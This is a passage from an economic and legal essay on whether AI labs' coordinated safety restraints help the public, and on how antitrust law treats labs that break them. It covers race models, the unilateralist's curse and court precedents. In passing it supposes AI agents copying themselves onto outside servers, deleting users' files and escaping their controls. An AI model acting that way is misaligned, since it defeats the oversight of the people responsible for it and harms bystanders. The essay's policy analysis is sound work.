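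Tobacco is an imperfect guide to AI because most people killed by smoking are smokers. Their deaths are a terrible harm, but they count as external harm only if the term includes harm to buyers who misjudge or cannot control what they buy. Illness in a smoker's family and the bills that other taxpayers pay are external in the strict sense.

Crane's category is also narrower than the condition above. In the example, a competitive industry's 80 units are worth $3,200 to their buyers after costs, so the industry does net harm only when h is above 40. But the extra output that follows the cartel's collapse does net harm when h is above 20. So when h is between 20 and 40, the collapse lowers welfare even though the industry as a whole does more good than harm. A person can therefore think that frontier AI greatly benefits the world and still think that a particular developer should not have broken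 a particular restraint.

### Why a cartel is rarely the best remedy

A cartel is still not a good way to reduce harm, even though at h = 30 it yields welfare of 1,200, against 800 under open competition. It raises the price of every unit, dangerous or not, and leaves each unit as harmful as before.

Suppose instead that every firm has to follow a safety rule, which adds $10 to the cost of a unit and cuts the harm from $30 to $5. If the firms still compete on price, they sell 70 units at $30, and welfare is

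(100 − 30 − 5) × 70 − 70²/2 = 2,100.

Buyers pay half the cartel's price, and outsiders suffer $350 of harm in total instead of $1,200. A profit-seeking cartel would not adopt the safety measure by itself, because it would reduce the cartel's profit from $1,600 to $1,225.

The next table compares these arrangements with some others, all starting from harm of $30 a unit.

| Arrangement | Price | Units sold | Total external harm | Welfare |
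| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open competition | 20 | 80 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Cartel | 60 | 40 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Competition with a tax of $30 on each unit | 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Cartel that follows the safety rule | 65 | 35 | 175 | 1,662.50 |
| Competition under the safety rule | 30 | 70 | 350 | 2,100 |
| Competition with a tax on the harm itself | 35 | 65 | 325 | 2,112.50 |

A flat tax on each unit raises the product's price but gives no one a reason to make it safer. If the government taxes the harm instead, a firm can pay $30 a unit in tax, or spend $10 on safety and pay $5 in tax, and it will choose the second. Plott makes this point in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* with the example of a factory whose smoke damages a neighbouring business, arguing that taxing the factory's product is generally the wrong remedy and that the smoke should be taxed instead. In *The Tobacco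 Deal*, Paul Klemperer and Jeremy Bulow applied similar reasoning to cigarettes, advising public health advocates to prefer a tax on tar and nicotine to one on the number of cigarettes.

For AI, the equivalent of taxing smoke would be to limit the dangerous behaviour, such as agents copying themselves onto outside servers, and leave companies free to compete on price and everything else.

With a safety rule in place, the ordinary definition of a maverick covers both firms that raise welfare and firms that lower it. If firms follow the rule but fix prices, a maverick that undercuts them raises welfare from 1,662.50 to 2,100 once full competition returns. If firms already compete on price and one of them skips the safety measure, that firm can charge just under $30 and take the whole market. It earns about $700, its customers save almost nothing, and outsiders suffer $1,750 more harm, so welfare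 falls from 2,100 to 1,050.

The firms that kept to the rule then have no customers, however much their owners care about safety. The economist Andrei Shleifer described this mechanism in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). When misconduct lowers a firm's costs, competition can spread it to firms whose owners would rather avoid it. Child labour was one of his examples. Shleifer did not conclude that competition harms ethics in the long run, because it also makes societies richer, and richer societies can afford better conduct.

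Cartels have further drawbacks that total welfare doesn't measure. At h = 30, a cartel costs buyers $2,400 and gains the firms $1,600, which matters if the buyers are poorer than the shareholders. Hemel reworks his beer market example, assuming that poor people drink the beer, rich people own the brewery, the two groups share the harm equally, and a dollar is worth half as much to the rich. Monopoly then lowers welfare from 8 to 4, although it raised the total in dollars from zero to 8. Hemel also points out that a monopolist able to charge each buyer the most they would pay has no reason to sell less. In the example above, it would sell all 80 units, so the harm would not fall.

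### Rare disasters

Most of the harm that people fear from AI autonomy would come from a single catastrophe, rather than building up with each unit. A system might serve its customers well for a year before causing one, or might never cause one. The condition still applies if we replace h with an expected loss. A release is then harmful if the probability of catastrophe it adds, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the value of the release.

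Suppose a release is worth $10 billion to its users and its maker, but could raise the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Each percentage point it adds to that chance carries an expected loss of $10 billion, so the release is harmful if it adds more than one point. If the loss were $300 billion, closer to the damage that Amodei feared from a botnet, the threshold would be about 3.3 points.

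Every term in this sum is hard to estimate. The benefit is only what users gain over the products they would otherwise have. If the restraint would have delayed the system by six months, the benefit of breaking it is six months of use, not the system's whole value. Likewise, the added probability is the probability of the loss if the firm releases now minus the probability if it keeps to the restraint. This difference is small if a foreign developer is about to release the same thing, or if nobody would use the delay to make the system safer. A trillion-dollar figure for the loss already includes a judgement about what dollar value to put on deaths.

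Estimates of harm differ widely even for a product as old as beer, where researchers can count crashes and hospital bills. Hemel cites one by Tremblay and Tremblay that puts the harm to others at 85 cents a drink in 2016 dollars, and another from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that puts the social cost of alcohol at $2.26. The second figure is higher partly because it includes costs to the drinkers.

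With AI, the probability of disaster usually determines the answer. If the release adds 0.1 percentage points to that probability, the expected loss is $1 billion and the net benefit is $9 billion; if it adds 5 points, the expected loss is $50 billion and the net cost is $40 billion. Two people who differ on the probability can therefore disagree about whether the maverick helps or harms the public, even if they agree about the product, its customers and the size of the disaster.

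Experience will not settle this quickly. If each release carried a 2% chance of disaster, twice the threshold, there would still be about a 36% chance of fifty releases without a disaster. Averaging expert opinion doesn't remove the difficulty either. If nine experts say 0.1% and the tenth says 20%, the average is about 2.1%, and the release fails because of one person's estimate. The median is 0.1%, which passes easily. Fears can be mistaken, and a regulator who defers to the most worried expert will block many harmless products.

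A regulator can sometimes act without a precise number. Hemel argues that a merger authority can act without finding the best quantity if it knows that a change moves the market towards that quantity and not too far past it. In the disaster example, estimates of 3% and 30% lead to the same decision, but estimates on opposite sides of 1% lead to different ones.

Safety measures can raise net value more than a ban does. Suppose the release adds 2 points of risk, which makes its net value minus $10 billion. A restraint that blocks the release raises that to zero. If $1 billion of testing and repairs would cut the added risk to 0.2 points, the release would be worth $7 billion after subtracting its costs and the remaining risk.

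### Taxes, liability and regulation

Most economists would say that antitrust is the wrong tool for dealing with this kind of harm. They would have the government tax the harm, make firms pay for it afterwards or ban the dangerous conduct, and otherwise let firms compete. Hemel agrees that a competitive market with a tax equal to the harm is generally best. The government gets the money that a cartel would have kept, and it can adjust the tax when the product becomes safer.

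A tax that covers the harm also restores the ordinary presumption in favour of mavericks. With h = 30 and a tax of $30, competing firms sell 50 units, which is the best quantity if no safer version exists. A cartel would sell 25, and breaking it would raise welfare from 937.50 to 1,250. Hemel therefore finds the case for tolerating market power weaker for cigarettes than for beer. Combined federal and state cigarette taxes averaged $2.21 a pack by 2009, already within the $1 to $10 range that Gruber and Koszegi estimated to be optimal, while inflation had been eroding federal beer taxes since 1991.

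But the objection assumes that the tax or the rule exists. Hemel gives several reasons why it often does not. A tax usually needs legislation, which many people can block, and voters dislike the word "tax". Producers know what they stand to lose and are already organized, while the future victims of a drunk driver do not know that they will be victims. The future victims of an AI system are no better placed to lobby.

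Liability has a different weakness when the loss exceeds the developer's assets. Suppose a release by a developer with $50 billion in assets raises the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster by 2 percentage points. The expected harm is $20 billion. The developer can't pay more than it owns, so its expected bill is only $1 billion, and it will go ahead if it expects to make $2 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap, but only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

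Regulation can act before the harm occurs, but it may come late. If the length of the tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, a rule that takes two years to write will apply to systems that can handle tasks 64 times as long as those its drafters had in mind. Until the rule takes effect, the practical choice may be between a private restraint and none. In that case the relevant comparison is between 1,200 and 800, even though 2,100 would be better than both.

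The private restraint could keep the better remedy from being adopted. Hemel regards this as perhaps the most worrying effect of tolerating market power, though he thinks the effect could also be the opposite, since small competitors might support a tax if the alternative were a giant rival. In the example, the cartel earns $1,600 that it would lose under competition and a tax, and it could spend much of that on lobbying against the change. Firms that follow a common safety rule while competing on price earn no such profit, so they have much less reason to resist a law that replaces the rule. An agreement on pacing could resemble either case, depending on whether it also protects the leading companies' prices and market shares.

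## Which mavericks the reversal covers, and reasons to doubt it

A firm can break with its rivals in several ways, and most of them help the public even when the product is dangerous. Four made-up AI developers illustrate the difference between mavericks that help the public and those that harm it: a discounter, a corner-cutter, a safety entrant and a foreign developer.

The discounter keeps every safeguard the industry has agreed on but charges less. In the worked example, such a firm raised welfare from 1,662.50 to 2,100. Its price cut would have reduced welfare only if each unit had caused more than $17.50 of harm despite the safeguards, rather than $5, because the extra units are worth an average of $17.50 more to buyers than they cost to make. Harm could be that high, since lower prices also make agents cheaper for criminals, but that would be a reason to strengthen the safeguards before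 resorting to high prices.

The corner-cutter, which releases agents without the safeguards, is the firm that cut welfare from 2,100 to 1,050 in the worked example. It clearly fits the reversal if the safeguards prevent more harm than they cost. In the example, they cost $10 and prevented $25 of harm per unit. If they had prevented only $4, dropping them would have saved the public $6 on each of 70 units, and the corner-cutter would have been an ordinary, useful maverick.

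The safety entrant sells a safer, less autonomous agent that its rivals had agreed to neglect. (The US government accused carmakers of something similar over smog controls in 1969.) Suppose the usual agent costs $20 and does $30 of harm to outsiders, while the safer one costs $30 and does $5. Outsiders get most of the benefit, and buyers will switch only if the safer agent is worth at least $10 more to them, perhaps because it is less likely to delete their files. If it is worth $12 more, the entrant can charge just under $32 and win all 80 sales, which cuts the harm to outsiders from $2,400 to $400. This maverick deserves more protection than the usual presumption gives it, because outsiders gain as well as customers. If the safer agent is worth only $5 more to buyers, the entrant sells nothing, but it still shows regulators that a safer design is possible.

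The foreign developer never joined the restraint, and no contract or statute binds it to comply. Its agents may do as much harm as the corner-cutter's. But the presumption in favour of mavericks helps an authority decide whom to protect, and an authority that cannot bind this developer has no such decision to make about it. The developer still matters because it changes what the restraint on everyone else achieves.

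### How rivals react

Rivals usually respond to a release, though the analysis so far has mostly assumed that they don't. Suppose an agent without safeguards is worth $10 billion to its users and adds half a percentage point to the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, an expected loss of $5 billion. If the other labs hold back, the public gains a net $5 billion. If three of them match the release, each adds another $5 billion of expected loss but perhaps only $1 billion of benefit, because customers already have a similar agent. The total benefit is then $13 billion and the total expected loss $20 billion. A regulator should count against the maverick only the rival releases it provoked, not those that rivals were about to make anyway.

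When one member of a price cartel undercuts the others, they punish it by cutting their own prices, which benefits the public while it lasts. When one AI lab weakens its safeguards, other labs may also take away its advantage by dropping theirs, but this harms people outside the industry. Threatening to drop safeguards in response is therefore a poor way to enforce a safety restraint, because carrying out the threat causes the harm the restraint is meant to prevent.

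Two leading labs have published how they might respond to a maverick. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it.

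A lab can easily remain more protective than a firm with no safeguards, so the clause depends mostly on its condition about overall risk. That condition is weakest when several labs apply it in turn. Once one unguarded agent is on the market, each lab might honestly conclude that adding another makes no meaningful difference. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, since a criminal needs only one such agent, but not for accidents, because each additional agent can cause one. The clause also may not last. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation in May, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it by August.

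Anthropic now makes its strictest promises conditional on what its competitors do. It once committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider, the change was smaller than it looked because the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

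In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic makes two promises to delay any "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one competitor at the same level lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

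The same policy rewards the safety entrant. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. OpenAI's charter goes further, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first (quoted in Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The charter does not define such a project or say how close it must be, so a rival seems unlikely to rely on the promise.

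For Google DeepMind, the evidence is a remark by its chief executive rather than a clause. Semafor reported that he had suggested, as Anthropic's chief executive had, that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. The remark shows that he feels the same pressure, but not which safeguards the company would relax, or when.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) uses a small mathematical model to examine how far this pressure could push firms that would rather be careful. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

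A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team minds losing to a rival as much as a disaster. When μ is large, skill counts for more than recklessness, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If they all choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

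se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, no team cuts safety. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams are perfectly safe, but five teams choose s = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the highest safety level the leader can keep without being overtaken is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, a leader that chose 0.5 would lose to a runner-up that chose just under 0.2, and the runner-up would prefer that gamble to coming second. The leader therefore has to drop to 0.3, where the runner-up could overtake it only by giving up safety completely.

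For μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, and the danger is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can make disaster less likely. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Even so, Armstrong and colleagues consider encouraging teams to merge the most helpful way to reduce their number, which is nearly the opposite of a merger policy that protects mavericks.

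The result about knowledge is a problem for pacing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, as the common yardstick (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Labs that published comparable scores would learn how close their rivals were, and if the limits then failed, they would be racing with full information. An evaluator could avoid much of this by telling rivals only whether a lab had kept to the limit. But some openness is probably unavoidable, because Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

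The model shows that an extra competitor can make all the others less careful, even if none of them wants a disaster. Its percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the race happens once, has a single winner, and lets teams choose any safety level, a freedom that a working restraint would remove. The model also has no customers to benefit from cheaper or earlier AI, so it can't show that an extra competitor lowers total welfare.

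### Mavericks with good intentions

Enmity drives that race, but a well-meaning maverick can also do damage. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each acts if they estimate that the result will be positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the auction version of this problem, the winner's curse, in which the winner may have overpaid because everyone else valued the item less.

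If each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking a harmful action good, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five firms could each release a dangerous agent, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten firms it rises to 65%, even though the average firm's judgement is no worse. Improving the average therefore doesn't help much if one outlier can act alone.

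The 41% figure assumes that firms err independently, which is doubtful for AI labs because they run similar tests and read the same research. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance would be 10%, and the truth probably lies between the two. The figure also assumes that every firm is altruistic, which makes it too low. If the prospect of revenue raised each firm's chance of a convenient mistake to 20%, the five-firm figure would be 67%.

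The unilateralist's curse can also make a restraint block too much. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the problem also arises when any one member of a group can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. Under coordinated pausing, when one lab's model fails a test, other labs stop work on similar models. If five labs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing a harmless model, the chance of a needless pause is 41%.

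A majority vote would deal with both errors. If each of the five firms independently has a 10% chance of making a mistake, the chance that at least three make it is less than 1%. But it is hard to decide who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote limited to those able to act leaves out people who decided early on that the project was a bad idea and never built the means to do it. It also leaves out everyone else the decision affects. A vote among frontier labs would exclude both groups.

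A sufficiently rational firm could correct for the curse on its own. Before releasing, it would estimate the value of the release on the assumption that every other firm had considered it and declined. In one of the paper's examples, when there are two such agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, on a scale where the typical error is 1. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes this point against readers who think the curse affects everyone.

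The correction works less well once the labs have an agreement. A fifth lab should take the reluctance of four others seriously if each has judged an agent too dangerous. But if they are holding back because they promised to, the fifth learns very little about what they believe and can reasonably ask to see the tests.

### The case for the maverick

Bostrom and colleagues concede that progress has often come from people whose contemporaries opposed them. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most people with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than failures such as Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859, and that earlier societies may have suppressed dissent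 so heavily that some excess dissent was useful. I don't see how anyone could settle this by counting famous cases.

 The better arguments for mavericks are about what a restraint prevents people from learning or doing.

One reason for doubt is that incumbents may exaggerate the hazard, and if every firm obeys the restraint, no release can show that it was unnecessary. Suppose a release is worth $10 billion. If the incumbents are right, it also carries an expected loss of $50 billion, and if they are wrong it carries none. At even odds, releasing it loses $15 billion on average. Testing first and releasing only if the incumbents prove wrong gains $5 billion on average, minus the cost of the test. The maverick would have to be at least 80% sure that the incumbents were wrong to justify skipping the test.

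That reply is good only if somebody can run a test that the incumbents do not control. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. They depend on the industry if AI companies or their investors pay them well, and if they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for those engineers' jobs. The argument from error therefore still holds against a restraint with no independent test and no end date. If the restraint has both, the argument supports giving the maverick access to the evidence, but not letting it experiment on the public.

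Mavericks might also improve safety methods, since engineers learn from systems in use and a lab without frontier models has less to study. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its policy, warning that responsible developers who paused alone would lose their ability to do safety research. But a lab can study an agent in a contained setting without selling it, and when engineers learn from an accident, outsiders suffer the harm. The objection is therefore fairly strong against limits on training but weak against limits on release. It also favours the safety entrant much more than the corner-cutter.

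Concentrated power is a harder problem. A few companies that decide together which systems anyone may have would hold a great deal of power, even if they used it carefully at first. OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in its November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, but also wrote there that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The market may tend towards concentration anyway. Felstead cites research by RAND that found features of a natural monopoly in the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

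The usual reply is that the discounter and the safety entrant can check the incumbents' power without endangering anyone, while a corner-cutter that wins the market may become the dominant firm, with worse habits than the firms it replaced. Both points are right, but they don't fully answer the objection. If the restraint helps a handful of companies become too powerful to regulate, people who never buy an AI product can suffer too. That is an external harm, and it should be counted along with the harm from unsafe agents. It matters most when the leading firms write the limit, enforce it themselves and can keep newcomers out.

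The remaining argument is that restraint may only hand the lead to less careful firms. In an essay that Felstead quotes, the Anthropic Institute warned that slowing down could make the world more dangerous if it allowed the most reckless developers to close the gap. Suppose a share d of the activity that a restraint stops moves to firms outside it, where it is k times as dangerous. The restraint then removes only

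1 − dk

of the original harm. If the outsiders are twice as dangerous, it still removes 80% of the harm when a tenth of the activity moves, but it does more harm than good when over half moves. If they are four times as dangerous, it backfires at a quarter.

Every lab can use this argument, including the least careful one. As Felstead observes, each may think it is more careful than its competitors and so should keep going, but they cannot all be right. Also, d is not fixed. Chhabra (2025), in Senate testimony on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China's Communist Party close the gap with the United States. If that is correct, export controls could keep d down among Chinese developers that no American agreement can bind, but they would not affect a careless lab in a country that can buy the chips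 freely.

Anthropic wants restraint, but its *2028* (2026), a paper from May, also calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The two aims are compatible as long as the lead lasts, so displacement is a serious objection to a long limit on training that covers only American labs. It is a much weaker defence of a lab that cuts corners, because a lab can keep up with its foreign rivals in research and still put safeguards on the agents it sells. A lab that refuses to do so is one of the less careful firms that people who make the displacement argument warn about.

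## Whether safety is a defence in United States antitrust law

A safety restraint can make the public better off and still be illegal. Suppose four labs each have an autonomous agent ready to sell, and they agree to delay release for six months to make their agents safer. The delay costs their customers $2 billion, but the customers gain $0.5 billion because the safer agents are less likely to delete their files. People who never buy an agent avoid $6 billion of expected harm. Leaving aside the labs' own profits, the pause is worth $4.5 billion to the public. A court that counted only the effects on customers would find a loss of $1.5 billion.

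It also matters to a lab that wants to leave the pause whether an American court may count the $6 billion. If the pause is illegal, a lab that breaks it is competing as the Sherman Act requires, and the other three can't enforce its promise. Precedent is fairly clear that preventing harm to outsiders does not justify an agreement to sell less. It is more favourable to safety agreements that also benefit customers.

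### Why a court might refuse to hear the defence

A coordinated pause has the form of an output restriction, which is an agreement to limit the production, development or availability of a product. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements under the per se rule. Because the Court wrote "ordinarily", the labs have some room to argue for an exception. The college sports association in that case had limited how many football games colleges could show on television. The Court considered its justifications, because teams cannot play one another without agreeing on some things, but ruled against it. The labs would likewise have to persuade a court to consider their justifications, and then to accept them.

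*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main reason to think they would fail at the second step. The society's code of ethics forbade its roughly 69,000 members, some of whom designed bridges, airports and factories, to bid against one another on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee, and could start again with another if they could not agree. When the government sued, the society argued that engineers under pressure to offer the lowest price would do worse work and endanger the public.

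The trial judge made no finding on whether that was true, and the Supreme Court held that none was needed. Justice Stevens explained that a court applying the rule of reason examines how a restraint affects competition. It does not ask whether competition is good for a particular industry, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. Felstead quotes the Court's description of the society's defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Act.

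The Court also rejected an exception for dangerous products. It reasoned that such an exception would amount to repealing the statute, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all do serious harm if badly made. This passage is the hardest for AI labs to overcome. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that follows a failed test, because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a badly designed bridge also endangers people who never hired the engineer, so the size of the possible disaster is a better ground for distinguishing AI than the identity of the victims.

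The labs could also point out that the engineers' ban was much broader than a pause after a failed test. It covered every project and client, even simple projects and sophisticated clients. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was illegal but worried that the majority's reasoning would also condemn worthwhile ethical rules. A concurring opinion does not bind later courts, though, and the majority's reasoning did not depend only on the ban's breadth.

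*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is closer to the problem of outsiders. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants at the city's expense, refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though it was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low, that the boycott got poor defendants better lawyers, and that the city would not have raised the fees without it.

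The city paid the lawyers, so the defendants in those criminal cases were not the buyers. The Court was therefore assuming a benefit to third parties that the government had failed to provide. Hemel gave a similar reason for tolerating some market power, which is that those who suffer a harm often cannot get a tax or a rule passed. The decision shows that an American judge is unlikely to accept this argument as a defence, even if Hemel is right about welfare. Labs that pause would give up some money, at least at first, whereas the lawyers wanted more for themselves. A jury might find the labs more sympathetic for that reason, but it would not be a defence under the per se rule.

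### Dentists and college athletes

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court applied the same reasoning to an agreement to withhold X-rays rather than lower prices. Dental insurers wanted patients' X-rays so that they could decide whether a cheaper treatment would do. A group of Indiana dentists agreed not to send them, arguing that an insurer who looked only at X-rays might refuse to pay for treatment that a patient needed.

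The Court ruled unanimously against the dentists. It saw their argument as a version of the engineers', because they claimed that customers who got the information they wanted would make dangerous choices. It also found no evidence that insurers' use of X-rays had harmed anyone. Labs with good test results would have better evidence than the dentists did, but the Court had already rejected the dentists' defence and treated the lack of evidence as a further weakness.

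The Court also held that refusing to compete on the package of services offered does the same kind of damage as refusing to compete on price. An agreement between labs to leave a feature out of an agent could therefore be illegal even if the agent's price fell. The dentists also argued that Indiana law might prohibit insurers from using X-rays in this way. The Court replied that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice merely because it might be unlawful. So three labs could not defend a boycott of a reckless fourth by arguing that its product broke the law, and would have to report it to the authorities instead.

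The most recent of these cases is *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). College athletes challenged limits on the education-related benefits, such as paid internships, that colleges could offer them. The NCAA sought lenient treatment, partly on the ground that it served the aims of higher education. Justice Gorsuch wrote for a unanimous Court that it had regularly refused special treatment to restraints that serve social objectives other than competition, and that an organisation that wants an exception has to ask Congress.

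The Court considered the association's claim that some fans like college sport because the players are amateurs, and that limits on pay therefore preserve a choice for viewers. The association lost because its limits on education benefits were much stricter than that purpose required. A social aim can therefore help a defendant if customers value it as part of the product, but not because it benefits society at large.

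*Alston* left open the related question of whether benefits in one market can excuse harm in another. The limits hurt athletes, who sell their labour, while the claimed benefit went to fans, who watch games. The Court had rejected such a trade-off in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), a merger case, but the athletes did not press this point, so the Court did not decide whether it applied to them. Even a favourable answer would help the labs little, because their $6 billion is harm that people avoid as bystanders, not a gain from stronger competition in another market. Many of those people may also subscribe to an AI service, and a court could perhaps count some of the harm to them, but only if it looked beyond what they get for their subscriptions.

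Lawyers still disagree about how far this line of cases reaches. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes several unnamed antitrust experts. One says *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from weighing a safety benefit against harm to competition. This expert adds that the antitrust agencies have no expertise in such balancing, and that accepting safety as a justification would encourage other industries to offer their own social goals as justifications. Another expects the ordinary rule of reason to be enough for whatever legitimate cooperation AI safety now needs.

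### Safety agreements that can survive

Both experts could be right, because many safety agreements do not restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several things labs could do together: test one another's models, report near misses, exchange alignment methods and pool computing power for safety work. None of these requires a lab to hold back a product. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

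If an agreement restricts what the labs sell, they need to show that it helps competition or customers. One way is to present it as a product standard. Rivals often agree on what makes a helmet or an electrical plug safe, and courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a company complained that a trade association had taken too long to certify its new rod for oil wells. The federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for the association, which had only given its opinion of the product and left oil companies free to buy uncertified rods.

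A published safety test for agents would be in a similar position if customers could read the results and buy what they liked. The antitrust risk is greater if the labs promise not to sell any agent that fails, and greater still if a few of them control the test, as happened with electrical conduit in the *Allied Tube* case. A fixed six-month pause is not really a standard, because a lab whose agent is already safe has to wait as long as the others.

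Suppose the four labs agree instead to release each agent as soon as it passes an open test. If a six-month delay costs customers $2 billion, each month costs them about $0.33 billion. If repairs take one month, customers lose $0.33 billion from the delay and gain $0.5 billion from the repairs, so the agreement would benefit them even if a court counted only the effects on customers. Customers break even if the repairs take six weeks. If the repairs take the full six months, customers are $1.5 billion worse off, as under the original agreement.

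### Restraints that support a joint project

Another route is the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which Judge William Howard Taft set out in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898). A restraint is ancillary if it is subordinate to a separate, legitimate arrangement and reasonably necessary to make that arrangement work. For example, someone who sells a bakery may promise not to open another one next door, because a buyer would otherwise pay much less for the shop. Courts judge ancillary restraints under the rule of reason, even if they would condemn the same restraint on its own.

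The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied this doctrine in *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021). Its decisions bind the California court hearing the lawsuit against the AI companies. AMN supplied travelling nurses to hospitals and used a rival, Aya, as a subcontractor. Aya had promised not to poach AMN's employees. The court found the promise ancillary because AMN could hardly work with a rival that might use the relationship to take its staff.

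Labs could use the same reasoning to defend a joint project to repair a flaw they all share. Each lab would have to tell the others how its agent escaped its controls, and it might refuse if they could use the details to overtake it. A promise to use the details only for repairs would be a good candidate for an ancillary restraint, and a promise to hold back the affected agents during three weeks of joint testing might also qualify.

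The six-month pause is harder to defend this way. If the labs can repair the flaw together while each decides for itself when to release, the joint project doesn't need the pause. The labs could reply that none of them will lend its best safety researchers to the project while a rival keeps all of its own working on its next product. That may be true, but they would need evidence. And if the labs agreed only to pause, there is no joint project for the pause to support.

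Even if they succeeded, the restraint would still be judged under the rule of reason. The Ninth Circuit requires that the restraint be reasonably necessary to the project's procompetitive purpose. Preventing $6 billion of harm to bystanders is worthwhile, but it is not a procompetitive purpose under the cases above.

### Safety as part of the product

The labs could also argue that safety makes the product better. The Ninth Circuit accepted a version of this argument in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), where the maker of the game *Fortnite* challenged Apple's rule that iPhone users get their apps through Apple's own store. The court agreed that security and privacy were legitimate justifications for the rule, because many users value them and they distinguish the iPhone from phones with more open systems.

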